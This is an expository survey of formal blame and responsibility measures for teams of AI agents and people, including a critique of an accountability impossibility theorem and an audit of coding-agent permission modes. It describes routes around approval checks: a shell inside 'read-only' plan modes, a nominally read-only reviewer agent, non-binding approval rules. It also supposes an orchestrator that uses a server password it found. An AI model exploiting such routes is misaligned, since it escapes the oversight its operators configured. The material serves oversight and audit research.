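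Suppose the engineer is on holiday, and the model reviewer believes that approving a change at once carries a 10 per cent risk of double charging. Running a payment test first would reduce the risk to 1 per cent at an extra cost of 20 units. Refusing the change would remove the risk but cost 50 units, because the shop would lose sales while it waited for a fix. With N at 100, the payment test gives 0.09 × 0.8, or 0.072, and refusing gives 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05. The reviewer's blameworthiness is the larger figure, 0.072. With N at 1,000, the figures are about 0.088 and 0.095, so refusing determines the result instead.

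Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation, which leaves much to the analyst's judgment. The costs they mention include emotional upheaval and death, which have no clear counterpart for a language model, so an analyst would probably count the company's losses in money and time instead. It is also unclear how to establish what probabilities a model assigned to an outcome, so using the beliefs that a competent reviewer would have held seems more practical.

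*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) sets a stricter condition that does not need probabilities. An agent or coalition is to blame for an outcome only if the outcome occurred and the agent or coalition knew how to prevent it. If the model reviewer had to choose between two versions of the page, and knew that one was faulty but not which, it could have prevented the fault but would not have known how, so it would not be to blame.

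### Dividing a group's blame

A measure that considers one agent at a time can assign almost no blame to anyone for an outcome the group could easily have avoided. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) illustrate this with 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, concludes that holding back would not save the fish, and overfishes too. Each one's blameworthiness is therefore close to 0. The checkout reviewers could be in the same position if they both approved a change they knew to be faulty, each certain that the other would approve it anyway.

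Friedenberg and Halpern assess a group's blameworthiness by comparing the probability of the outcome with what it would have been if the group had coordinated differently. They then reduce the difference according to how demanding that coordination would have been, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do for an individual's alternative action. Fishermen are therefore very blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on fines, but not if they had no common language.

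They divide the blame among members with Shapley's formula, in which v(S) becomes the blameworthiness of group S. They justify this choice with three conditions:

- The members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Renaming the members does not alter their shares.
- A member that contributes at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another has at least as large a share in the first.

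Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

Suppose that all three members of the checkout team knew about the fault and each expected the others to go ahead. If acting differently had no downside, any group that includes the orchestrator has a blameworthiness of 1, because the orchestrator could have declined to submit the change. The two reviewers together also have 1, since they could both have refused, but each reviewer alone has 0. The formula gives the orchestrator 2/3 and each reviewer 1/6. These match the Shapley-Shubik figures, but here they measure the power to prevent a release.

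If the reviewers could hardly communicate, their blameworthiness as a pair might be only 0.4. The orchestrator would then contribute 1 in the four orders where it arrives first or second and 0.6 in the two where it arrives last, for an average of about 0.87. Each reviewer's share would fall to about 0.07.

The results also depend on whose beliefs the analyst uses. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a committee of seven in which a bill needs four votes to pass and fails because five members vote no. One of the five thinks that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes and that members could have raised this by putting pressure on one another. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and her share is 0.073. If she thought the pressure less effective, the group's blameworthiness would fall to 0.317, but her share would rise to 0.079 because her vote would matter more.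 An analyst who wants the shares to add up to the group's total must therefore use one set of beliefs for every member.

Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients rather than from a particular amount of each. On this view, requiring members' shares to add up to the whole is a mistake for some groups. This objection seems less of a problem for the checkout team, where the rule specifies what each member's act can do, than for agents that write a plan together.

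### The objection that active members receive too much blame

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley-based methods tend to assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. An orchestrator takes part in almost everything its team does, so it could receive most of the blame for any failure, even if a reviewer was supposed to catch the fault.

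Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a partial answer, because their Shapley shares reflect what agents could have prevented. They imagine two autonomous vehicles approaching a snowy junction, where they will crash unless at least one stops. When braking, the first vehicle has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash.

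To give each coalition a value, Mu and Najib keep its members' actual behaviour and assume that everyone else does their best to prevent the crash:

- With both vehicles in the coalition, neither brakes and the probability of a crash is 1.
- With only the first, the second brakes and the probability is 0.6.
- With only the second, the first brakes and the probability is 0.2.
- With neither, both brake and the probability is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

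The first vehicle's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2), or 0.64. The second vehicle's is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6), or 0.24. The shares sum to 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided. The two behaved identically, but the first has the larger share because it was more likely to stop if it tried. The same calculation would apply to two compulsory reviewers who both skipped their tests, where one usually catches faults and the other often misses them.

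An agent does not get a large share just for being busy. An orchestrator that sent a hundred messages but could not have prevented the fault would get no share. The checkout orchestrator still gets a large share because it can stop every release. The formula does not account for the company having employed the reviewers specifically to find faults, which would require a rule about each member's duties.

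Qi and colleagues propose such a rule for systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and refers other cases to a person. They hold the person responsible for a mistake only if the AI referred the case and the person would have made the same mistake. Otherwise, they hold both the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible. Their scheme includes the designer, who is not a player in the voting game, but does not specify how much responsibility each party bears.

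### Assumptions that language model teams break

The calculations for the checkout team assume fixed members, known rules and separable choices. Agent teams can violate all three.

An agent can start other agents during a run, which can change each member's index. If a second copy of the model reviewer joined the checkout team with the same power to approve, the Shapley-Shubik index would be 3/4 for the orchestrator and 1/12 for each of the three reviewers. The engineer's index would fall from 1/6 to 1/12, even though the engineer's permissions had not changed. If the analyst treated the two copies as one member because they always agree, the engineer's index would stay at 1/6.

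The written rules may also be incomplete. If the orchestrator has found the password to the live server, its actual index on either measure is 1, and each reviewer's is 0.

Separability means that an analyst can vary one member's choice while keeping the others fixed. The Banzhaf index also treats every combination of choices as equally likely. If the orchestrator submits everything and the model reviewer approves 95 per cent of it, the engineer's choice settles 5 per cent of cases rather than the 25 per cent the index gives. Observed approval rates could correct that figure. But the orchestrator also writes the summary that the reviewers read, so changing its choice might change theirs.

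*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) allows for this kind of dependence by turning a causal model into a game in which agents act in sequence. In its example, a detection system notices an obstacle and signals to a driving assistant, which brakes because the human driver is distracted. Disabling either system would have led to a collision, so both helped to prevent it. The paper proves that a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid it, provided that the other agents behaved as the model prescribes. An analyst could treat the orchestrator's summary as an early move and the approvals as responses to it.

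The method requires a finite number of options and no causal loops. Agents that revise their views in reply to one another seem to form a loop, but an analyst can remove it by treating each message as a separate variable. A long conversation would then need a very large causal model, and someone would have to specify how each agent responds to every possible message.

Mu and Najib relax the assumption that an action's result is certain, and their method covers runs of several steps. They assume that each agent chooses its action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. A language model's behaviour often depends on the earlier conversation, so the state would have to include that conversation.

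*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) also covers decisions with more than two possible outcomes. It measures an agent's influence by its menu, the set of outcomes the agent could bring about given what the others report. In a yes-or-no vote, a pivotal member's menu contains both results and anyone else's contains one. If the orchestrator could submit any of three page designs and a reviewer would approve whichever it chose, the orchestrator's menu would contain four outcomes, including no change. Once the orchestrator had submitted a design, the reviewer's menu would contain at most two. The theory covers only procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, a condition that open-ended negotiation between agents may not meet.

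All three approaches still require the analyst to list the agents in advance. The analyst could include every helper that the orchestrator might start, but would then have to specify each helper's possible actions before it existed.

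## A theorem on autonomy and accountability in mixed human and AI groups

Formal measures of blame assume that an analyst can divide responsibility among a group's members. In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga argue that for some groups of people and agents, no division is acceptable. They set four conditions for a fair division, and their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem gives a level of autonomy above which no division can meet all four. If the theorem holds for real teams, a company could tell from a team's design that it will be unable to hold individual members accountable for some outcomes.

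### Responsibility gaps

The theorem is a mathematical version of an older worry. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operator who follows a machine's manual is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody controlled it, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

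Decision rules can also produce responsibility gaps, even in groups made up only of people. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) holds a member responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that member alone could have guaranteed a different one. Suppose the checkout orchestrator never submits an urgent fix. By this test, nobody is responsible for the page staying broken. The orchestrator could not have guaranteed a release, because both reviewers might have refused, and the reviewers could not have guaranteed one, because they cannot submit anything.

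Naumov and Tao prove that, when members can see all earlier choices, a yes-or-no procedure has no gaps only if every possible course of events includes a point where one member could decide the outcome either way. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. The retailer could close its gap by letting the orchestrator release changes on its own, but that would remove the review.

### The autonomy profile

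Tibebu and Shemtaga describe people and AI agents with a single causal model, written as a set of equations. Each member's action depends on its internal state, what it observes and chance. The outcome depends on everyone's actions and outside circumstances. An analyst can fix one member's action and calculate how the probability of an outcome changes.

Each agent also has an autonomy profile with four parts, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

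| Part | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 1 − I(agent's beliefs; supervisor's beliefs) ÷ H(agent's beliefs) | Beliefs that nobody could infer from the supervisor's |
| Executive | 1 − probability that the agent's action is one the supervisor would approve | Actions outside what the supervisor would approve |
| Evaluative | Distance between the agent's and the supervisor's ratings of outcomes ÷ the greatest possible distance | Goals that differ from the supervisor's |
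| Social | Messages the agent initiates ÷ (messages it initiates + messages a person directs + 1) | Contact with others that no person asked for |

In the epistemic formula, H is the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, and I is the amount of it that knowing the supervisor's beliefs would remove. If knowing the engineer's beliefs about a change would remove a fifth of the uncertainty about the orchestrator's beliefs, the orchestrator's epistemic autonomy is 0.8. If nine in ten of its actions are ones the engineer would not approve, its executive autonomy is 0.9. For social autonomy, an agent that starts 12 exchanges itself and 7 at a person's direction scores 12 ÷ (12 + 7 + 1), or 0.6. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an agent sends no messages.

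Executive autonomy measures how far an agent departs from what a person would do, not whether it acts without a person. An orchestrator that releases changes overnight with nobody watching scores 0 if it does only what the engineer would have done. Most companies would probably stop using an agent that scored 0.9.

The theorem depends only on compound autonomy, the product of the executive and epistemic parts. For this orchestrator, compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The evaluative and social parts enter a summary index but not the theorem. A conflict between an agent's goals and its supervisor's therefore affects the result only if it changes what the agent believes or does.

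### The four conditions and the threshold

A division gives each member a share of responsibility for a type of outcome, such as double charging. Tibebu and Shemtaga state four axioms that the shares must satisfy:

- **Attributability:** a member can have a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share cannot exceed its foresight, meaning the probability of the outcome given the member's action and what it knew at the time.
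- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a chosen minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if people and agents form a feedback loop, in which each member's output influences the next and the last influences the first. The checkout team has no such loop during a review, because the reviewers cannot send a change back. If the engineer could return a change with comments and the orchestrator then revised it, the two would form a loop.

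threshold = 1 − 1 ÷ |C_min|

C_min is the smallest loop that includes both people and agents, and |C_min| is the number of people and agents in it. The four axioms conflict if every agent in any mixed loop has compound autonomy above the threshold.

The engineer and the orchestrator form a loop of two, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The orchestrator's 0.72 is above it, so no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. If the smallest loop had five members, the threshold would be 0.8, and the theorem would not rule out a division.

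None of the three worked examples in *The Accountability Horizon*, as first specified, exceeds its threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga introduce the problem with a hospital system that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' protocol. In their model of a hospital, however, the program that allocates resources shares a loop only with another program, so its autonomy does not count. The two agents in the loop with a doctor score 0.255 and 0.175, below the threshold of 0.667. A group of traders and trading agents comes closer, at 0.621 against a threshold of 0.667. The third example has no loop because officials review the AI systems' output but give the systems no feedback.

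Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot resolve the conflict while autonomy stays the same. Tools that made an agent easier to predict could resolve it, but Tibebu and Shemtaga count this as reducing the agent's autonomy. If better explanations lowered the orchestrator's epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.5, its compound autonomy would fall to 0.45, just below the threshold for a loop of two.

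### How the proof works

The proof has four steps, illustrated here with the engineer and the orchestrator:

1. Choose an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. By Attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share of it.
2. To foresee this outcome, a member must predict what the others in the loop will do. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that an agent's compound autonomy limits how well anyone can do so, and that no member's foresight can exceed 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can exceed 0.28 either.
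3. Add the largest possible shares. Two members can carry at most 2 × 0.28, or 0.56.
4. By Completeness, the shares must add up to 1. The remaining 0.44 cannot go to anyone.

With five members, the limit in step 3 would be 5 × 0.28 = 1.4, so there would be no contradiction. In general, the contradiction arises when the number of members multiplied by (1 − compound autonomy) is less than 1, and rearranging this gives the threshold.

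The Foreseeability Bound limits each share, which conflicts with the total that Completeness requires. Attributability prevents anyone outside the loop from taking the remainder. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

### Problems with the proof

The arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 is sound, but steps 1 and 2 are open to question. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that outsiders cannot affect the chosen outcome because fixing an outsider's action leaves the loop's equations unchanged. But the equations can stay the same while their inputs change. If the manager had asked for a different fix, the engineer and the orchestrator would probably have produced a different page. The manager would then have affected the outcome and could have a share of it.

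Step 2 also seems to fail for a loop with two members. The orchestrator's unpredictability limits what the engineer can foresee, but the orchestrator may still be able to foresee its own actions. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that an agent must also predict how others will respond to it. But the only other member of this loop is a person, and the model gives people no autonomy scores, so nothing in the model caps the orchestrator's share at 0.28.

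Defining foresight as the probability of an outcome creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose 95 per cent of the changes that the engineer and the orchestrator work on eventually go live. The engineer can then expect a given change to go live with a probability of about 0.95 without being able to predict any of the orchestrator's edits. This probability is far above the supposed maximum of 0.28. In an appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga include this base rate in their limit on what one person can foresee about one agent, but leave it out of the limit that the theorem uses.

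Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. If one release in fifty charges customers twice, and neither member has a particular reason to suspect this one, each has a foresight of about 0.02. Their shares add up to at most 0.04, even if the orchestrator has no autonomy.

This contradicts the claim that an acceptable division of responsibility always exists below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument for that claim requires the members' foresight to total at least 1. They justify this requirement with a legal test under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. But that test identifies who caused the harm, not how likely the harm was beforehand. The threshold therefore does not reliably separate teams that can divide responsibility acceptably from teams that cannot. It is least reliable for rare accidents, where a company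 may most need to know who should be held responsible.

### Whether the axioms are fair

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness partly by citing the legal principle that someone can be sued for every actionable harm. They also cite Bovens, a scholar of public accountability, for the view that leaving responsibility unassigned is a failure of governance. They allow a weaker version in which the shares need only reach a chosen total, γ. The threshold then becomes 1 − γ ÷ |C_min|. If γ were 0.5, the threshold for the engineer and the orchestrator would rise to 0.75, and a team at 0.72 would pass.

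Societies already accept that nobody is responsible for some accidents. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a real problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga count him among those who think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty.

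This seems right for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, provided that the victims are compensated. It is less reassuring when an organisation gains from the accountability gap. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe et al., 2026) cites research showing that some organisations treat a lack of accountability as a resource and do not want to fix it.

The Foreseeability Bound is harder to defend than Completeness. A driver who speeds through a town may have only a one in a thousand chance of hitting someone, but few people would limit the driver's responsibility for a death to a thousandth. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the bound partly on proportional causation, a legal approach that ties liability to the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. That probability can be close to 1 after the event, however unlikely the harm was beforehand.

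Joint and several liability also departs from this bound, because it lets a court hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm that the court cannot divide between them. Suppose the retailer had bought the orchestrator from one firm and the model reviewer from another, and a court found both firms liable for the double charging. Customers could claim their full loss from either firm, though not twice. The court might ask whether each firm should have foreseen the harm, but it would not reduce a firm's liability to the probability that the firm would have assigned to the harm.

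Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the doctrine in support of Completeness, because it leaves no part of the harm unassigned. But it gives each firm a share of 1, and the total of 2 breaks a rule that shares must add up to exactly 1. They also accept the doctrine as a precedent for holding groups accountable above the threshold, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals.

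### Agents that cannot answer for their share

The theorem allows AI agents to carry responsibility on the same terms as people. Nguyen and colleagues quote Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgment and perhaps impose consequences. They argue that AI systems cannot be the actor in this relationship because nobody can sue or punish them. They conclude that accountability is unachievable in some arrangements because no suitable actor is available.

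They reached this view through a literature review and 27 interviews, and turned it into 20 diagnostic questions. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, they found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, the agent was the only identifiable actor because its operator remained unknown.

A division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms and still be useless if agents cannot be held accountable. Suppose a loop contains one person and four agents, each with a compound autonomy of 0.72. The group is below its threshold of 0.8. Under the theorem, the person can carry at most 0.28 of the responsibility for an outcome that arises within the loop, so the agents would carry at least 0.72.

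*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a more practical arrangement, in which an identifiable party is accountable for each agent's actions and for the guardrails that constrain it. At the retailer, that party could be a manager with the power to change the agents' permissions. Naming the engineer would risk creating what *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), citing Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is held liable for failures they could not prevent.

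### Why the threshold rises with size

The formula implies that a larger loop can tolerate more autonomy, because each extra member can take another share. This conflicts with the usual view, described in *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*), that responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems.

The two claims concern different things. Twenty people can split a bill into smaller amounts than two can, but finding out who ordered what takes longer. The theorem covers only whether the shares can reach the total. It probably still overstates how easily large loops can do this, because it keeps the limit on each member's foresight the same as the loop grows. If a member had to predict two agents, and could predict each independently with probability 0.28, its foresight would be 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08. Five such members could carry only about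 0.39 between them, so a loop of five would also fail.

The threshold also depends only on the size of the smallest loop. Suppose a group's only loop has five members, and the company then lets the engineer exchange messages directly with one of the agents. The smallest loop now has two members, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. By the theorem, closer human contact could make accountability impossible, unless the conversation also made the agents more predictable. Tibebu and Shemtaga advise organisations to avoid small loops, for instance by preventing agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses within the same decision. The checkout team's engineer would then lose the chance to have a faulty change corrected.

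### Simulated groups and published replies

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their results on 3,000 synthetic groups, each with five people and five agents. They randomly assigned the autonomy scores and the links between members, using three link densities. Every group with a mixed loop and a compound autonomy above its threshold had a shortfall in responsibility, and no group below its threshold did.

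The program calculated both the threshold and the shortfall from the formulas in the proof. In those formulas, the shortfall is positive exactly when compound autonomy exceeds the threshold, so only a coding mistake could have made a group contradict the theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the experiments show only that the model is internally consistent, not that it describes deployed systems.

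To test whether it does, a researcher would have to estimate the profiles of real teams. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating epistemic autonomy by comparing agents' predictions with people's, and executive autonomy from records of approvals and rejections. Small errors in these estimates could change the result. If the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 were each 0.05 too low, the true compound autonomy would be about 0.81 instead of 0.72, and 0.81 is above the threshold for a loop of five.

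There appears to be no published critique of the theorem. Blanchette's paper, on the open repository Zenodo, treats the impossibility as proven, though Blanchette also reports having derived it independently. Blanchette applies it to legal proceedings over criminal risk assessment, algorithmic discrimination and medical decisions, and proposes that institutions refuse to grant authority where nobody can establish who or what caused a result. Because the paper starts from the theorem, it is not an independent check of the proof.

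## Audits of what a configured system permits

The calculations for the checkout team started from a known release rule. In a real system, the rule may not be written down in any one place, because it results from permission settings, approval prompts, the tools each agent can call and the helpers each agent can start. An auditor can work out the rule by finding which combinations of people and agents could produce a given result, without waiting for the team to act.

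Chen and colleagues published AuthorityLens, a method for auditing what a configured system permits, in September 2026 and applied it to three coding agents. Some of their findings are surprising given the names of the settings. In one product, a planning mode that is supposed to leave files unchanged permitted the same outcomes as the ordinary working mode.

### From settings to coalitions

The auditor first lists the outcomes of interest. Each entry describes a result rather than the tool that produces it, so the same list can be used for systems with different tools. Chen and colleagues count a deployment only if the running application changes, not if only the stored code is updated. They count a password or key as replaced only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

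The auditor then fixes the starting conditions, such as the account an agent runs under, the installed software and any permissions that someone has already given. A person counts as taking part in the outcome if they must approve it afresh, but not if they only gave a standing permission. If the engineer had told the release platform last month to accept everything the orchestrator submits, today's release would need only the orchestrator. Starting a helper agent also counts as preparation, so the first agent takes part in what the helper does later only if the result requires the first agent to act again.

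Next, the auditor finds the minimal sufficient coalitions for each outcome, which are the groups of principals that can bring it about but could not if any member were missing. For a checkout release, the two coalitions are the orchestrator with the model reviewer and the orchestrator with the engineer.

This step has to cover every permitted route to the result. If an agent has two tools that can change the same file and only one requires approval, the agent can use the other to change the file without approval, however strictly the first tool enforces the requirement.

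A system's members and resources can also vary while its settings stay the same. Suppose the checkout orchestrator can read the password to the live server only on some days. On those days it is a minimal sufficient coalition by itself, and on other days it needs a reviewer. AuthorityLens finds the minimal coalitions for each situation and keeps them all. Across all the situations the settings allow, the smallest number of principals needed for a release is one, but the audit still records that a reviewer is needed on the other days.

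### Three measures

Suppose the list has N outcomes and the system can bring about R of them. For each of those R outcomes, m(x) is the number of principals in the smallest sufficient coalition. The first two measures describe the whole system:

System Authority = R ÷ N

Authority Separation = Σ m(x) ÷ R

System Authority is the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about. Authority Separation is the average number of principals it needs for one of them. The third measure describes a single principal, p:

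Principal Authority of p = Σ [1 ÷ d(p, x)] ÷ N

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition that includes p. An outcome adds 1 if p can bring it about alone, 1/2 if p needs one partner, and 0 if p belongs to no minimal sufficient coalition for it.

Chen and colleagues compare three designs for a single outcome. If the outcome were sending a payment, the first design would let a payments agent send it alone. The second would add another agent that could also send it alone, and the third would require a reviewer to approve what the payments agent prepares.

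| Bank | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Authority Separation | Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The payments agent | 1 | Payments agent 1 |
| Second | The payments agent; the other agent | 1 | Payments agent 1, other agent 1 |
| Third | The payments agent with the reviewer | 2 | Payments agent 1/2, reviewer 1/2 |

All three banks have a System Authority of 1, because each can send the payment. The second and third banks both have two principals, but only the third needs both to send it. The scores at the second bank add up to 2 because Principal Authority measures what each principal could do, not their share of a fixed total.

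In the checkout team, the orchestrator, the model reviewer and the engineer each have a Principal Authority of 1/2 for a release, because each belongs to a minimal sufficient coalition of two. The coding program has a score of 0. These scores do not reflect the orchestrator's veto. If the company required approval from both the reviewer and the engineer, the only minimal sufficient coalition would have three members, and the engineer's score would fall to 1/3 even though the engineer would gain the power to block a release.

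Principal Authority does reflect one difference that the Shapley-Shubik index does not. Suppose the company changed the rule so that either the orchestrator alone or the two reviewers together could release a change. The orchestrator's Shapley-Shubik index would stay at 2/3 and each reviewer's at 1/6. The orchestrator's Principal Authority would rise from 1/2 to 1, because the orchestrator would no longer need a partner, while each reviewer's would stay at 1/2.

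An average over all of a principal's coalitions might seem fairer than using only the smallest. But suppose an auditor has found that an agent can act with one partner, and then discovers another route that needs two. The average would fall from 1/2 to 5/12, although the agent has lost nothing. A meaningful average would also need to reflect how often each route occurs, which the settings do not reveal. Chen and colleagues show that their formula for a single outcome is the only one that meets three conditions:

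- A principal in no minimal sufficient coalition scores 0.
- A principal whose only opportunities are in coalitions of k members scores 1/k.
- Further opportunities that need at least as many members do not change the score.

They regard the third condition as the substantive assumption. It suits a company that wants to know the most an agent could do, but a company interested in an agent's usual influence could reasonably reject it.

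### An audit of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues drew up Agent-599, a list of 599 outcomes covering files, programs, networks, user accounts, software delivery, databases and business records. They audited Codex, the open-source agent OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI in 13 configurations. For each, they read a fixed version of the source code and tested operations in controlled environments with synthetic data and credentials. They supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves, so the results show what a system can do when its reviewers approve.

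The Codex settings differ in what the agent can do without approval and who reviews its other actions. OpenAI describes a mode in which Codex works inside a sandbox that limits its file and network access, and asks for approval before going beyond it. These requests go to the user in the setting that Chen and colleagues call Ask, and to a reviewer agent, which they call the Guardian, in Auto. Full Access removes the file and network limits and the approval prompts.

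OpenCode has two main modes. According to OpenCode, Build is the default for writing code, while Plan explores and plans without editing ordinary project files.

The *Policy engine* page of Gemini CLI's documentation describes four modes. Default requires confirmation for most tools that write, Auto-edit may approve some of them automatically, Plan is read-only, and Yolo approves tools automatically. Chen and colleagues audited each mode with and without Model Review, an optional check by a separate reviewing model.

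| Configuration | Outcomes possible, of 599 | Needing one principal | Needing two | Needing three | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
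| Gemini Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with Model Review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

Full Access adds only two outcomes to what Codex can do in Ask mode. Both involve sessions that are already running, whose limits a later approval cannot lift. The main agent, which Chen and colleagues call the Assistant, can achieve 318 of the 599 listed outcomes (53 per cent) alone in Ask mode, and all 599 in Full Access. A company that compared the two settings only by what Codex can accomplish would miss this large change in whom Codex needs.

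OpenCode's Build and Plan modes match on every outcome on the list, even though Plan blocks the agent's ordinary editing tool. Blocking it makes no difference because Plan leaves the agent a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and shell commands can also change files. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode has no sandbox enforced by the operating system and allows most actions inside a project by default.

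In Gemini CLI, by contrast, Plan removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. In all three products, a general tool for running commands opens up a large part of the list because it can start other programs, such as databases and network clients. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor guide to its authority, since one shell can give it more authority than dozens of specialised tools.

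Model Review leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged but requires one more principal for most of them. In Default mode, it raises Authority Separation from 1.857 to 2.837. The increase is 0.98 (541 ÷ 552) because 541 of the 552 outcomes need the additional principal, while the other 11 finish before the review takes place.

The audit also found that some approval rules did not bind, which Chen and colleagues reported privately to OpenAI and OpenCode before publishing.

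### Replication and separation

Principal Authority shows whether an added agent duplicates an existing agent's power or divides it. Adding a copy that can act independently leaves the existing agent's score unchanged, while adding a mandatory reviewer lowers it.

Helpers that an agent starts tend to replicate its power, at least in these three products:

| Helper | Principal Authority of the helper | Principal Authority of the main agent |
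|---|---|---|
| Copy of the Assistant in Codex Ask or Auto | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Copy of the Assistant in Codex Full Access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode's General, Explore, Build and Plan helpers, in Build mode | 0.896 each | 0.896 |
| Gemini's Generalist in Yolo, without Model Review | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Gemini's Investigator in Yolo, without Model Review | 0.115 | 0.916 |
| Gemini's CLI Help in Yolo, without Model Review | 0.000 | 0.916 |

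OpenCode's Explore helper is the clearest case of a role being a poor guide to authority. OpenCode describes it as searching and reading without editing files, yet it can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. Gemini's Investigator has no shell, so it can produce only 69 outcomes, all of them reading tasks. CLI Help has access only to internal documentation and can produce none.

An approval requirement has the opposite effect and lowers the Assistant's score. In Codex Ask, the Assistant can produce 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its Principal Authority is (318 + 279 ÷ 2) ÷ 599, or 0.764, compared with 1.000 in Full Access. The user's score is 0.233. In Gemini's Yolo mode, Model Review lowers the Assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450.

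Separation can also lower a person's score. Model Review reduces the user's Principal Authority in Auto-edit from 0.319 to 0.213. The same 382 outcomes still require the user, who now shares each of them with two agents instead of one. A company that tracked only this score could wrongly conclude that its staff had lost control over some decisions.

A reviewer may also be able to act alone. The Guardian in Codex Auto has a Principal Authority of 0.457, about twice the user's score in Ask, because it can produce 134 outcomes alone as well as approve requests. Most of these outcomes are reading tasks, but 27 change something other than an ordinary file, such as terminal settings. The Guardian's permissions are nominally read-only, but that restriction covers files, not everything else it can reach.

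### Separation of duty

Separation of duty, which companies applied to people long before they applied it to agents, means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone, as when one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Chen and colleagues trace the idea in computer security to Clark and Wilson, who compared commercial and military security policies in 1987. Later researchers defined it for whole tasks, requiring several users to hold the necessary permissions between them without prescribing the steps they take. With that approach, a designer chooses how many people a task should need, then assigns permissions to match. AuthorityLens starts with an existing system and determines the number it actually requires.

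Some designers build the separation into the software that runs the agents. *L3M* (2026) describes such software, in which an agent can give permissions to the agents it starts but never to itself. It also shows how to split a software build between one agent that compiles the program but cannot run it and another that runs the finished program but cannot change it. In the terms of AuthorityLens, compiling a harmful program and then running it would need both agents, if no other route existed.

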